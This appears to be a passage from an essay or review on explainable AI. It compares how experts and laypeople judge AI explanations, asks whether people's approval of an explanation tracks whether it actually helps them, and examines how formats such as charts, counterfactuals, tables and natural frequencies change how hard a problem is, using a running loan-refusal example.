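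The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more direct comparison. Physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations of AI diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

One might have guessed the opposite from Mattioli and Pelillo's account, which recommends counterfactual or mechanistic explanations for justifying an intervention, the physician's job, and narratives for patients. Perhaps patients like counterfactuals because they want to know what they could have done differently, or could still do. Satisfaction alone doesn't show whether the patient proxies needed something different from physicians or just preferred it. To find out, the researchers would have to test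 whether counterfactuals helped the proxies more than they helped physicians, for instance in deciding when to seek a second opinion.

There is better evidence of a real difference in how people deal with mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the tool was wrong, its polished explanations could persuade people of the wrong diagnosis. This effect became much weaker with clinical training, though it did not disappear. Doctors, unlike people without medical knowledge, could test the explanations against their own reasoning. Taste can't easily account for this difference, because the diagnoses can be checked.

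### Kinds of knowledge and kinds of goal

One explanation for experts and another for laypeople is not enough, because "expert" covers too many things. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* replaces the word with three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is the theory found in textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory and use tools, which people learn through practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's own life. Each kind can concern machine learning, the wider social setting, or the field that the data come from.

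In the loan example, the auditor may have formal knowledge of credit law but know little about machine learning. The loan officer has practical knowledge of loan files and how errors get into them. The applicant, whom most schemes would call a layperson, may be the only one who knows that she made the payment on time. Leaving the missed payment out of her explanation because she isn't an expert would hide it from the person best able to correct the record.

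The framework describes needs separately, at three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that serve them, and immediate tasks. Two loan officers with the same training could have different tasks, and an auditor and an applicant could both want to know whether the lender treats people fairly. A person's needs also change as they become familiar with a system, even if their job title stays the same.

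This vocabulary helps researchers decide whom to recruit for an experiment. If they want to know whether an explanation helps people who know lending but not machine learning, they can look for exactly those people. It is less useful for personalising explanations. With three kinds of knowledge in three settings, there are nine things that someone may or may not know, which makes 512 possible profiles before we consider what each person wants to do. The framework's developers showed that it could describe the people in 58 research papers. This shows that the categories are broad enough, but not that each of them affects which explanation works.

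### How little personal traits predict

Many researchers hope to go further and fit explanations to an individual's personality or habits of thinking. Nimmo and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, tested how much such characteristics affect how people use a system, how well they understand it and how far they trust it. Their 149 participants used a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its choices. Very few characteristics made a difference, and only age and openness to experience, a personality trait, influenced how well people actually understood the system.

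This is a serious warning to anyone who wants to build explanations around personality, but it doesn't prove that traits never matter. A study of 149 people is more likely to miss a correlation of 0.1 than to detect it. The findings about age and openness also need repeating, because when researchers test many characteristics, one or two may appear to matter by chance.

The result is also easier to reconcile with the skin-condition study than it may seem, because medical training gives people specific knowledge for judging a diagnosis and openness to experience does not. People's knowledge of the subject is a more promising guide to what they need from an explanation than their general traits are.

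Much of the variation may lie between cases rather than between people. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six clinicians linked the need for an explanation to the complexity of the patient's condition or of the decision, and only two linked it to a clinician's experience. One nurse contrasted choosing a patient's bed with diagnosing pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with another lung disease. The experts in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) had personal preferences, but they also objected that the system gave the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous.

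Similarly, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez found in *Towards HCXAI* that health professionals trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for clinical decisions, regardless of their experience or their knowledge of AI. Only 41 people filled in the questionnaire, and it measured trust in AI rather than judgments of its explanations. Still, these studies all suggest that designers should adapt explanations to the difficulty of the case before trying to adapt them to the reader's personality.

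Some preferences may have nothing to do with need. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 patients compared AI-written explanations of medical notes with the original versions. They preferred the AI's version in 70% of 270 comparisons and the original in 21%. They also answered 98% of the factual questions correctly, which suggests that their preferences differed because of taste rather than understanding, although the questions may have been too easy to reveal differences in understanding.

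### How to tell need from taste and noise

One set of ratings can't separate these causes. We can think of each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + explanation + person + match between person and explanation + noise

The "explanation" term is high for an explanation that people generally rate highly, and the "person" term is high for a lenient rater. The "match" term is high when a person likes an explanation more than one would expect from the other two terms. Need and taste both affect the match term. If each person rates each explanation only once, the researcher can't distinguish the match from noise.

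To tell noise from real disagreement, researchers can ask the same people to rate the same explanations again once they have forgotten their first answers. Wardatzky and colleagues did something similar with language models, running each one five times with a little randomness in its output. Of the 14 models, 8 gave identical ratings less than half the time. No person in the study rated the same explanation twice, so we don't know how much of the human disagreement was noise.

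Repetition still doesn't separate what people need from what they prefer. To separate the two, the researcher has to assign explanations at random, regardless of preference, and measure how well people do at a task.

| Cause of disagreement | Ratings by the same person a month later | Which explanation helps most at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Change unpredictably | The same one for everyone |
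| Harsh or lenient rating | Similar, and in the same order as other people's | The same one for everyone |
| Taste | Similar, but in a different order from other people's | The same one for everyone |
| Need | May or may not match what helps | Different ones for different people |

For the lender, the experiment could include people with and without experience of lending. Half of each group, chosen at random, would look for mistakes in files, and the other half would advise applicants on what to change. Within each of the four resulting groups, half would receive feature attributions and half counterfactuals. If attributions help everyone who looks for mistakes, and counterfactuals help everyone who gives advice, the lender should choose the explanation by the task and can ignore the reader's experience. If counterfactuals help only the advisers without experience of lending, it should consider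 both task and experience.

Such an experiment has to be large. A researcher can test whether counterfactuals help on average by comparing two halves of the sample, but testing whether they help one group more than another requires comparing the two groups' gains. If the groups are equal in size, each gain is estimated from only half the sample, and detecting a difference between them takes four times as many participants as detecting an average gain of the same size, for example 800 people instead of 200.

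## Whether liking an explanation means being helped by it

An experiment with 800 people is expensive. The lender could instead show applicants two versions of the refusal letter and ask which they prefer. This would work if people tended to like the explanations that help them. The view that the recipient's understanding decides whether an explanation is good relies on a similar assumption, because the easiest way to find out whether someone has understood is to ask her.

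### How well people know what they understand

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand everyday objects much better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants saw examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn a seven-point scale, then used it to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

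People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully account for the illusion.

People may overrate their understanding because they answer an easier question than the one asked. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts make it work. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that people rated themselves more accurately when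 told to think about mechanisms. Some of the illusion may therefore come from how researchers word the question.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of something unrelated. So the lower ratings don't come only from people discovering particular gaps, and failing to explain a zipper may make them more modest in general.

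An inflated rating doesn't always matter. Keil (2003) notes in *Folkscience* that people understand roughly how things work and can rely on others for the details. A driver who overrates her understanding of engines loses little if she knows a good mechanic. The applicant can rely only on the lender, because no one else can tell her how its formula works.

Rozenblit and Keil asked people about things they thought they already understood. People who have just received an explanation may be no better at judging their own understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them, for instance in an online video. They assume that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism. The applicant who reads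 that she has been in her job too briefly can repeat the reason to a friend, and may mistake being able to repeat it for understanding why the lender refused her.

The philosopher J. D. Trout used findings of this kind against theories that tie explanation to a sense of understanding. He argued that this sense often comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once we know it. Both can produce it whether or not the explanation is true, so it is poor evidence of understanding, and a theory of good explanation shouldn't depend on it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also separates understanding from the sense of it and argues that scientists may be subject to the same illusion.

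A feeling of understanding can be weak evidence of understanding and still be useful. Suppose half the applicants understand their letter, and 80% of those who understand it feel that they do, as do 60% of those who don't. An applicant who feels that she understands then has a 57% chance of being right, slightly better than the 50% we would have guessed without asking her. How far Trout's argument applies therefore depends on how often people who don't understand an explanation feel that they do, and this may vary from one kind of explanation to another.

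### Irrelevant neuroscience

Details that explain nothing can make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), using explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble setting their own knowledge aside. A bad one is that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. One can add to either explanation that brain scans link the mistake to circuits in the frontal lobes. This sounds scientific but doesn't help explain the mistake.

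Participants rated good and bad explanations that either mentioned the brain or did not. According to the summary in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, people without training found the bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but not the good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience class showed the same pattern. Experts were not impressed by the added neuroscience, and according to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they thought it made the good explanations worse.

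Later evidence for this finding is mixed. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate this finding and a related one about brain images had mostly failed. In their own experiments, people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study and judged whether the study was sound by whether its result agreed with what they already believed. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* found little evidence that pictures of the brain have a special influence.

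The effect of text has held up better. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and two other colleagues found it again with 322 people. People also found longer explanations more satisfying, but length did not account for the neuroscience effect. When they chose directly between a good explanation and a bad one, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Any reference to the brain had the same effect, with or without technical jargon. So the quality of an explanation does affect how satisfying people find it, but an irrelevant detail can outweigh quality.

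A refusal letter could have the same fault. "Your application did not meet our criteria" is a bad explanation because it only repeats the refusal. Adding "Our model analysed forty financial indicators" would not improve it, but some applicants might prefer the longer version.

### Goodness and satisfaction

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Robert Hoffman and colleagues (2018) separated the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers assess goodness in advance, using a checklist of criteria such as whether the explanation has enough detail. Users report satisfaction after they have some experience with the system. They rate on a five-point scale how much they agree that the explanation satisfies them, seems complete, or helps them judge when to trust the system.

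These statements are of different kinds. Only the applicant can say whether a letter satisfies her, but an experimenter can test whether it helps her judge when to trust the lender's program, by showing her some right and some wrong decisions and counting how many of each she accepts. She could rate the letter 5 out of 5 for this and be mistaken. Averaging her ratings for all the statements hides the difference between the kinds. The checklist has a similar weakness, because a researcher can be wrong about what will help users. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommended also testing users' knowledge of the system and their performance.

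### Ratings and performance side by side

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) measured both whether people liked an AI's explanations and whether the explanations helped them. Participants used the AI's advice to judge the fat content of meals. Their trust in the system and their preferences among explanations did not predict how well they decided. Neither did their ability to guess the AI's answer, which researchers often test instead of real decisions.

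In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people on programs that recognise objects in photographs. In the studies of birds, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the program's answer, but not the name of the species, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Two of the four explanation methods produced heatmaps. The other two matched parts of the photograph to parts of earlier photographs, and one of these arranged the matches in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a single explanation and said whether they thought the program was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one.

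| Method | Right answers that people believed | Wrong answers that people believed | Correct choices among four, when the program was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 76% | 58% | 46% |
| ProtoPNet (matching parts) | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree (matching parts in a tree) | 66% | 63% | 34% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the studies had no comparison group without explanations, so they don't show that the explanations caused the belief.

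GradCAM seems to work much better when people can compare four heatmaps, with 71% of their choices correct. But when the program was wrong, only 26% were correct, about what guessing would give. In those cases, people identified the species the program had chosen 54% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave people some information about the program's answer, but little about whether it was right.

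Participants also rated their understanding of the method, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after they read how the method worked, 3.8 after the task, and 3.5 after they learned their scores. The drop is small and may partly reflect disappointment, but several people said they had done worse than they expected and nobody said they had done better.

They still wanted the explanations. On average, they said they would give them up only for a program that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. Some may have had good reasons, such as wanting to investigate mistakes later. But anyone who wanted explanations in order to catch errors as they happened was willing to give up accuracy for something that had not helped them do so.

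A language model can make its explanations more or less persuasive, depending on its instructions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw some facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All but one group also read an explanation, which the researchers had told the model to write plainly, persuasively, or as propaganda with logical fallacies. One propaganda text called any doubt about a student a "baseless attack" on the student's potential. After each of 20 decisions, participants rated their confidence and then learned the right answer.

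Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often with a plain explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and perhaps also with a persuasive one (p < 0.09). The propaganda may have put people off, since they followed it less often than the plain explanations and took much longer to decide. The researchers found no evidence that explanations changed how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy (calibration).

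Following a fairly accurate AI more often should improve people's decisions. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if an explanation made people accept 10 more of its answers in every 100 decisions, whether right or wrong, they would accept about 7 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 4. For accuracy to stay the same, the extra reliance has to fall disproportionately on the wrong answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that it did, because people who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it. But each group had only 40 people per task, so the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

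Following an AI shows that its explanation has convinced someone, though not necessarily that they like it. The result is also relevant to Berger and colleagues' suggestion that people need feedback to benefit from explanations, because these participants got feedback on every decision. However, 20 decisions may be too few to learn from.

A longer explanation can also be more convincing without good reason. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People who saw the model's usual explanations tended to overestimate this. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The film viewers who rated unfaithful explanations above faithful ones also tended to favour longer texts.

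Researchers could measure how much of people's approval has nothing to do with an explanation's content by giving some participants a placebo, such as a random chart, and asking how satisfied they are. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used random charts to test performance instead. They showed 796 people bar charts explaining two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with charts from SHAP and 54.8% with random charts. With random charts, they may have chosen the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on this.

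### Losing a court case

Someone who loses in court may accept the ruling more readily if the court explains it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports a 2026 experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. All the answers were on seven-point scales:

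| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The experiment doesn't test whether this trust was deserved. The ruling was imaginary, so there was no fact about whether an appeal would have succeeded. In a real court it matters a great deal who gives up an appeal. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases, 20 of them wrongly, and that explanations reduce the number of appeals from 60 to 45:

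| | Appeals by the 20 who lost wrongly | Appeals by the 80 who lost rightly | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| An explanation that only reassures people | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| An explanation that helps people find mistakes | 18 | 27 | 45 |

The average intention to appeal can't distinguish between the last two rows. With the reassuring explanation, three fewer people challenge a wrong ruling. With the other explanation, six more people challenge a wrong ruling and 21 fewer appeal a correct one.

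People's opinions of a decision also depend heavily on whether they like the result. Pfeuffer and co-authors ran an online experiment with 929 people about AI systems that allocate resources, and found that a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness and trust. The court experiment avoids this problem because everybody in it lost. A lender that compares letters should likewise survey only people it has refused.

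The explanations may still have benefited the losers directly. UCD Smurfit School reports that a sense of being treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers varied the explanations, not the respect. But it fits the idea that a court owes people reasons because its rulings affect their lives, whether or not they can do anything about the rulings. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* similarly says that the right to contest a ruling respects litigants' dignity as well as helping to correct errors. The applicant who is about to emigrate can't use the lender's reasons, but she may reasonably care that it gave them. If she says she felt respected, she is reporting a benefit that testing her decisions would not reveal.

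However, someone can feel respected without being respected. An applicant who reads the false sentence about her job may think the lender considered her case carefully. If she later learned that her time in the job never counted, she would probably feel insulted and conclude that the lender had treated her badly from the start. Her first answer to the survey would have recorded only that she felt respected.

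### When approval and benefit have gone together

In some studies, people's approval of an explanation has been a better guide to whether it helps them. In experiments with visual puzzles and law-school admission questions, ratings agreed with accuracy on one task but not the other. Several conditions seem to make approval a better guide, though researchers have not systematically compared the possible reasons.

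People judge explanations better when they know the subject. The neuroscientists gave lower ratings to explanations with irrelevant neuroscience, and the doctors in the skin-condition study were harder to persuade of a wrong diagnosis than laypeople.

It also helps if the explanations don't differ in attractive but irrelevant ways. People could usually tell a good psychological explanation from a circular one unless only the circular one mentioned the brain. So the lender should compare letters of similar length and leave out impressive details unrelated to the refusal.

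Explanations can also show how reliable an answer is. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the language model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A convincing tone was then useful information, because the explanations sounded more certain when there was better reason to trust the answer.

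People may also like an explanation that helps them in one way but not another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes a study by Martens and colleagues (2025), who had a language model turn feature attributions and counterfactuals into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than the originals in about nine cases out of ten. When the stories replaced raw attributions, people also tended to do much better on tests of how the AI reached its decisions. But the stories made no difference to whether people agreed with those decisions. People who wanted to understand the AI had good reason to prefer the stories, but the study provides no evidence that the stories helped anyone make decisions.

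Finally, people seem to rate their understanding more realistically after they have tried to use it, as they did after explaining a zipper or seeing their scores on the bird task. Before the lender asks an applicant to rate its letter, it could ask her to predict whether she would get the loan after three more years in the same job, then tell her whether she was right.

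## Why one format makes a problem easier than another

The lender can test letters on applicants to find out which works best, but to choose which letters to test, it needs some idea of why a format helps. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, observe that two representations can hold the same information but require very different amounts of work from the reader. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could reconstruct each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if every inference that is quick and easy from either one is quick and easy from the other.

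In the loan example, the bar chart and the counterfactual differ in content, but the lender could remove that difference. Suppose it writes two letters. Both give the applicant's score of 49, the pass mark of 60, and her figures beside the average applicant's, and both state that each entry adds or removes points at a constant rate. One letter then shows bars of −10 for income, −15 for the missed payment and −6 for years at her address. The other continues: "You would have reached 60 with an income of €41,000, or with seven and a half years at your address. Without the missed payment you would have scored 64."

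A patient reader of either letter could work out everything in the other, so they are informationally equivalent. They are not computationally equivalent:

| Question | With the bars | With the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Which factor weighed most? | Find the longest bar. | €11,000 is worth 11 points, so her €10,000 shortfall cost 10. Five and a half years are worth 11 points, so her three missing years cost 6. The missed payment cost 64 − 49 = 15. Compare the three. |
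| What income would have got me the loan? | She was 11 points short. A €10,000 shortfall cost 10 points, so she needed €11,000 more, or €41,000. | Read it off. |

Neither letter is simpler overall. The lender has done one calculation in advance for each and left the other to the applicant.

### 138 places to look

Larkin and Simon divide problem-solving into search (finding the relevant information), recognition (noticing that the information fits a rule you know) and inference (applying the rule). They argue that format mainly affects search and recognition.

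In one of Larkin and Simon's examples, two weights hang from ropes that run over three pulleys, and the problem is to find how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first. Reaching the answer, five times as heavy, takes seven easy steps, such as "these two stretches of rope pass over the same pulley, so they pull equally hard". Larkin and Simon wrote the problem out as a list of statements and counted how many a simple program would have to look at if it searched the list in order. The total was 138. The last step alone took 31, because the program had to find two ropes mentioned far apart and then check that no third rope held up the weight. When they arranged the same statements by position, as in a drawing, the program took the same seven steps but never had more than two neighbouring places to look next.

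These counts come from a model, and a person wouldn't search so mechanically. But Larkin and Simon report that everyone they had watched work on the problem drew a sketch.

Drawings also help with recognition. In another of their examples, two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and meet between them, and the task is to prove that the resulting triangles are congruent. The description doesn't specify where the triangles are, so someone working only from the words has to construct them, while someone with a drawing sees them at once. Similarly, a sudden drop in approval rates at age 60 would be obvious to an auditor on a graph but easy to miss in a column of figures.

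A picture saves the reader from searching only if the information they need at the same time is close together. A bar chart of forty entries in alphabetical order has the same content as one sorted by size, but anyone looking for the main reasons has to search the alphabetical one.

### Graphs for comparing, tables for reading off

In 1991 Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed a similar theory about graphs and tables, which she called cognitive fit. In her theory, tables suit symbolic questions, which ask for exact values, and graphs suit spatial questions, which ask for comparisons. TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* quotes her explanation that when format and task match, people don't have to transform what they read before using it. For example, a table suits "How many points did I lose for the missed payment?", while a graph suits "Did I lose more points for that than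 for my income?"

Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested this by showing 128 MBA students a year of deposits and withdrawals as a graph or a table (*Decision making with visualizations* reproduces the materials). Matching the format to the task markedly improved performance on symbolic tasks. The results for comparisons were mixed. According to Wilson, Addo and colleagues (1994), in *The Joint Effects of Interactions between Data Display and Task Variables*, the students answered even spatial questions more accurately with tables, whereas a 1992 experiment by Coll found graphs more accurate for comparisons.

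Wilson and colleagues suspected that the two studies had used questions of different difficulty. They gave 36 business students an easy and a harder question of each type, once with a table of twelve quantities and once with a bar chart:

| Question | Table | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value, easy: the quantity in one period | 6.0 seconds, 100% correct | 10.2 seconds, 75% correct |
| Exact value, harder: the sum of two periods | 24.6 seconds, 86% correct | 20.7 seconds, 86% correct |
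| Comparison, easy: the larger of two neighbouring periods | 6.8 seconds, 97% correct | 6.5 seconds, 100% correct |
| Comparison, harder: which of four periods is closest to the midpoint between the highest and lowest | 36.6 seconds, 58% correct | 25.9 seconds, 58% correct |

The top and bottom rows fit Vessey's theory. The second row doesn't, because people added two quantities faster with the chart. Wilson and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure, so people could succeed by estimating from the chart. Requiring an exact total might have favoured the table. Each row is also based on a single question. Still, the difficulty of the question changed the relative speed of the two formats about twice as much as its type did.

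Difficulty also mattered in a later study. Bacic and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, measured the mental effort of 68 people directly. The fit between format and task affected effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected how long people took but not how accurate they were. A lender may therefore gain little by choosing a chart over a sentence when it has three reasons to report, but could gain much more when it has forty.

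The theory also applies to maps. Dennis and Carte (1998), in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, found that people decided faster and more accurately with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. A map shows neighbours directly, while someone with a table has to look them up.

"Comparison" covers more than one task, however. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI explanations that found tables particularly effective when users wanted to compare things. This seems to contradict Vessey, but seeing which of three bars is longest is a different task from looking up the same five entries for two applicants. The second task requires exact values side by side, which a table provides.

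The students in Vessey and Galletta's study preferred tables to graphs, and many could tell which format suited which task. Vessey and Galletta still concluded that giving managers the formats they want would do little to improve their performance, and that designers should study the tasks instead.

### Eight people out of 103

Numbers can also be easier or harder to use. Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 80% of those who have it, and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? The calculation with percentages is

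P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

The same problem can be stated for a group of 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 people with positive results have the disease, which is again 7.8%.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage called such counts natural frequencies. In experiments they published in 1995, people reasoned correctly about problems like this 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by McDowell and Jacobs gave lower estimates of 4% and 24%. The improvement is large, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

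The counts help because they already include how rare the disease is. "80 out of 100 people with the disease, and 96 out of 1,000 without it" also uses whole numbers, but the reader still has to adjust for the different sizes of the two groups. With 8 and 95, she only has to add and divide.

Percentages are easier to adapt to a different group of patients. A doctor at a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, can put that figure into the formula and get 48%, provided the test works equally well there. If she had only the counts, she would first have to work out the 80% and 9.6% from them. For a patient who wants to know what her result means, the sentence "About 8 in every 103 people with this result have the disease" is more useful than either format. The explainer should make an inference for people if most of them would get it wrong and they don't need to make it themselves.

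### Long rules and new terms

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the several reasons why explanations in the form of rules can be hard to use. They invented rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The three tasks were to predict what the system would recommend, to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, and to judge whether changing one fact would change that answer. Of the 900 people recruited online, 367 met the conditions for inclusion, mainly by passing the practice questions.

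New concepts slowed people most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time a correct answer took, while each extra line of rules added about 1 second. The effect of length was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several lines made no significant difference in either setting.

Unexpectedly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was spelled out inside the rules than when it had a name and a separate definition. For example, the lender could write "We refuse people with an unsettled record and an income below €35,000", and add that an unsettled record means a missed payment and less than five years at an address. The reader then has to go back and forth between the rule and the definition. This resembles the pulley problem, where information that the solver needed together was far apart. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions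 may make an explanation harder to scan, but they didn't test this.

None of the changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. People mostly gave higher difficulty ratings when they took longer. This is more encouraging than most results on the reliability of ratings, although people doing paid online tasks may rate slow ones as difficult simply because they dislike them.

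The effects were similar for all three tasks and in both settings, meals and medicines. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one setting, 19 were clearly in the same direction in both, and the other two were unclear in one of them. This suggests that some design rules, such as "avoid new terms", don't depend on the subject. But the evidence covers only one kind of explanation, and both settings had the same logical structure.

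People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. The rules contained everything they needed, but judging a change meant working through two cases instead of one. An applicant with the lender's full rules would have to do the same extra work to find out what to change, which is a good reason to tell her directly.

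### What the reader already knows

A format saves work only for people who know how to use it. Larkin and Simon mention people who read Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English fluently in Roman letters, but struggle to read Russian in Roman letters. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon reply that a diagram is largely useless to a student who hasn't learned to make inferences from it. An experiment that compares a familiar format with a new one may therefore measure differences in practice more than differences between the formats. Giving everyone time to practise with both would reduce this problem.

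Knowledge can also turn a helpful addition into a hindrance. In the late 1990s, the educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga and his colleagues taught electrical trainees about circuits. Beginners learned better when the diagrams had explanatory text built into them, because they couldn't make sense of the diagrams alone. More experienced trainees did better without the text, because they already knew what it said but still had to read it and fit it together with what they knew. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

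In the loan example, an applicant may need to read that a payment counts as missed if it arrives more than 30 days late. An officer who reads fifty explanations a day already knows this, and the definition will slow him down every time. The lender could put the definition behind a link for those who need it. But the officer might need a definition of "feature attribution" that a programmer would find tedious.

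### The cost of checking

Someone who could use an explanation to check an answer may still decide that checking would take too long. In the earlier example, 10 of the program's 50 refusals were wrong, each because of a payment recorded by mistake. Suppose the officer no longer recognises these mistakes on sight, and thinks that preventing a wrong refusal is worth 30 minutes of his time. If he checks a refusal thoroughly, he has a 20% chance of finding a mistake, so the check is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes to him. He won't reread the whole file, which takes 20 minutes, but he will check the refusal if the explanation names the payment and links to the bank record, because that takes only 2 minutes.

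In general, a check is worthwhile if

chance of finding a mistake × value of correcting it > cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, was an early demonstration that people weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way. In its five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and following the explanation took much less effort than solving it, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they were given explanations. They relied too much on the AI when the explanation was hard to follow, and did so less when they could earn more by being right.

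Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because anyone can trace a path and see whether it runs into a wall. Few loan decisions are so easy to check. But the maze result suggests why so many explanations make no difference on average. A loan officer may read a list of influential factors in seconds and still have the whole file to check. The list saves him no work, so he either checks the file himself or accepts the program's answer, as he would have without the list. This holds for anyone who means to check, whether or not Fok and Weld are right that explanations can help only by making answers easier to check.

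### Choosing a format

These findings suggest a procedure. Before choosing a format, the explainer should write down:

- the question that the recipient wants to answer, in the words they would use
- the steps they would have to take to get from the information to the answer
- what they already know, about both the subject and the format
- how they could check the answer, and how long that would take.

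The best format is then the one that leaves this recipient with the fewest hard steps while keeping the check cheap. For the three people in the loan example, the notes might look like this:

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should I change before I reapply? | Is anything in this file wrong? | How heavily does the formula count each entry? |
| Hard step | Finding changes worth at least 11 points | Finding the entries that could reverse the decision | Finding exact values and comparing them with the lender's policy |
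| Already knows | Her own circumstances | Common recording errors | Credit law |
| Check | Ask the lender to score the changed figures | Open the original record | Run invented cases |
| Format | Two or three counterfactual sentences | A short list in order of points, each with a link to the record | A table of weights |

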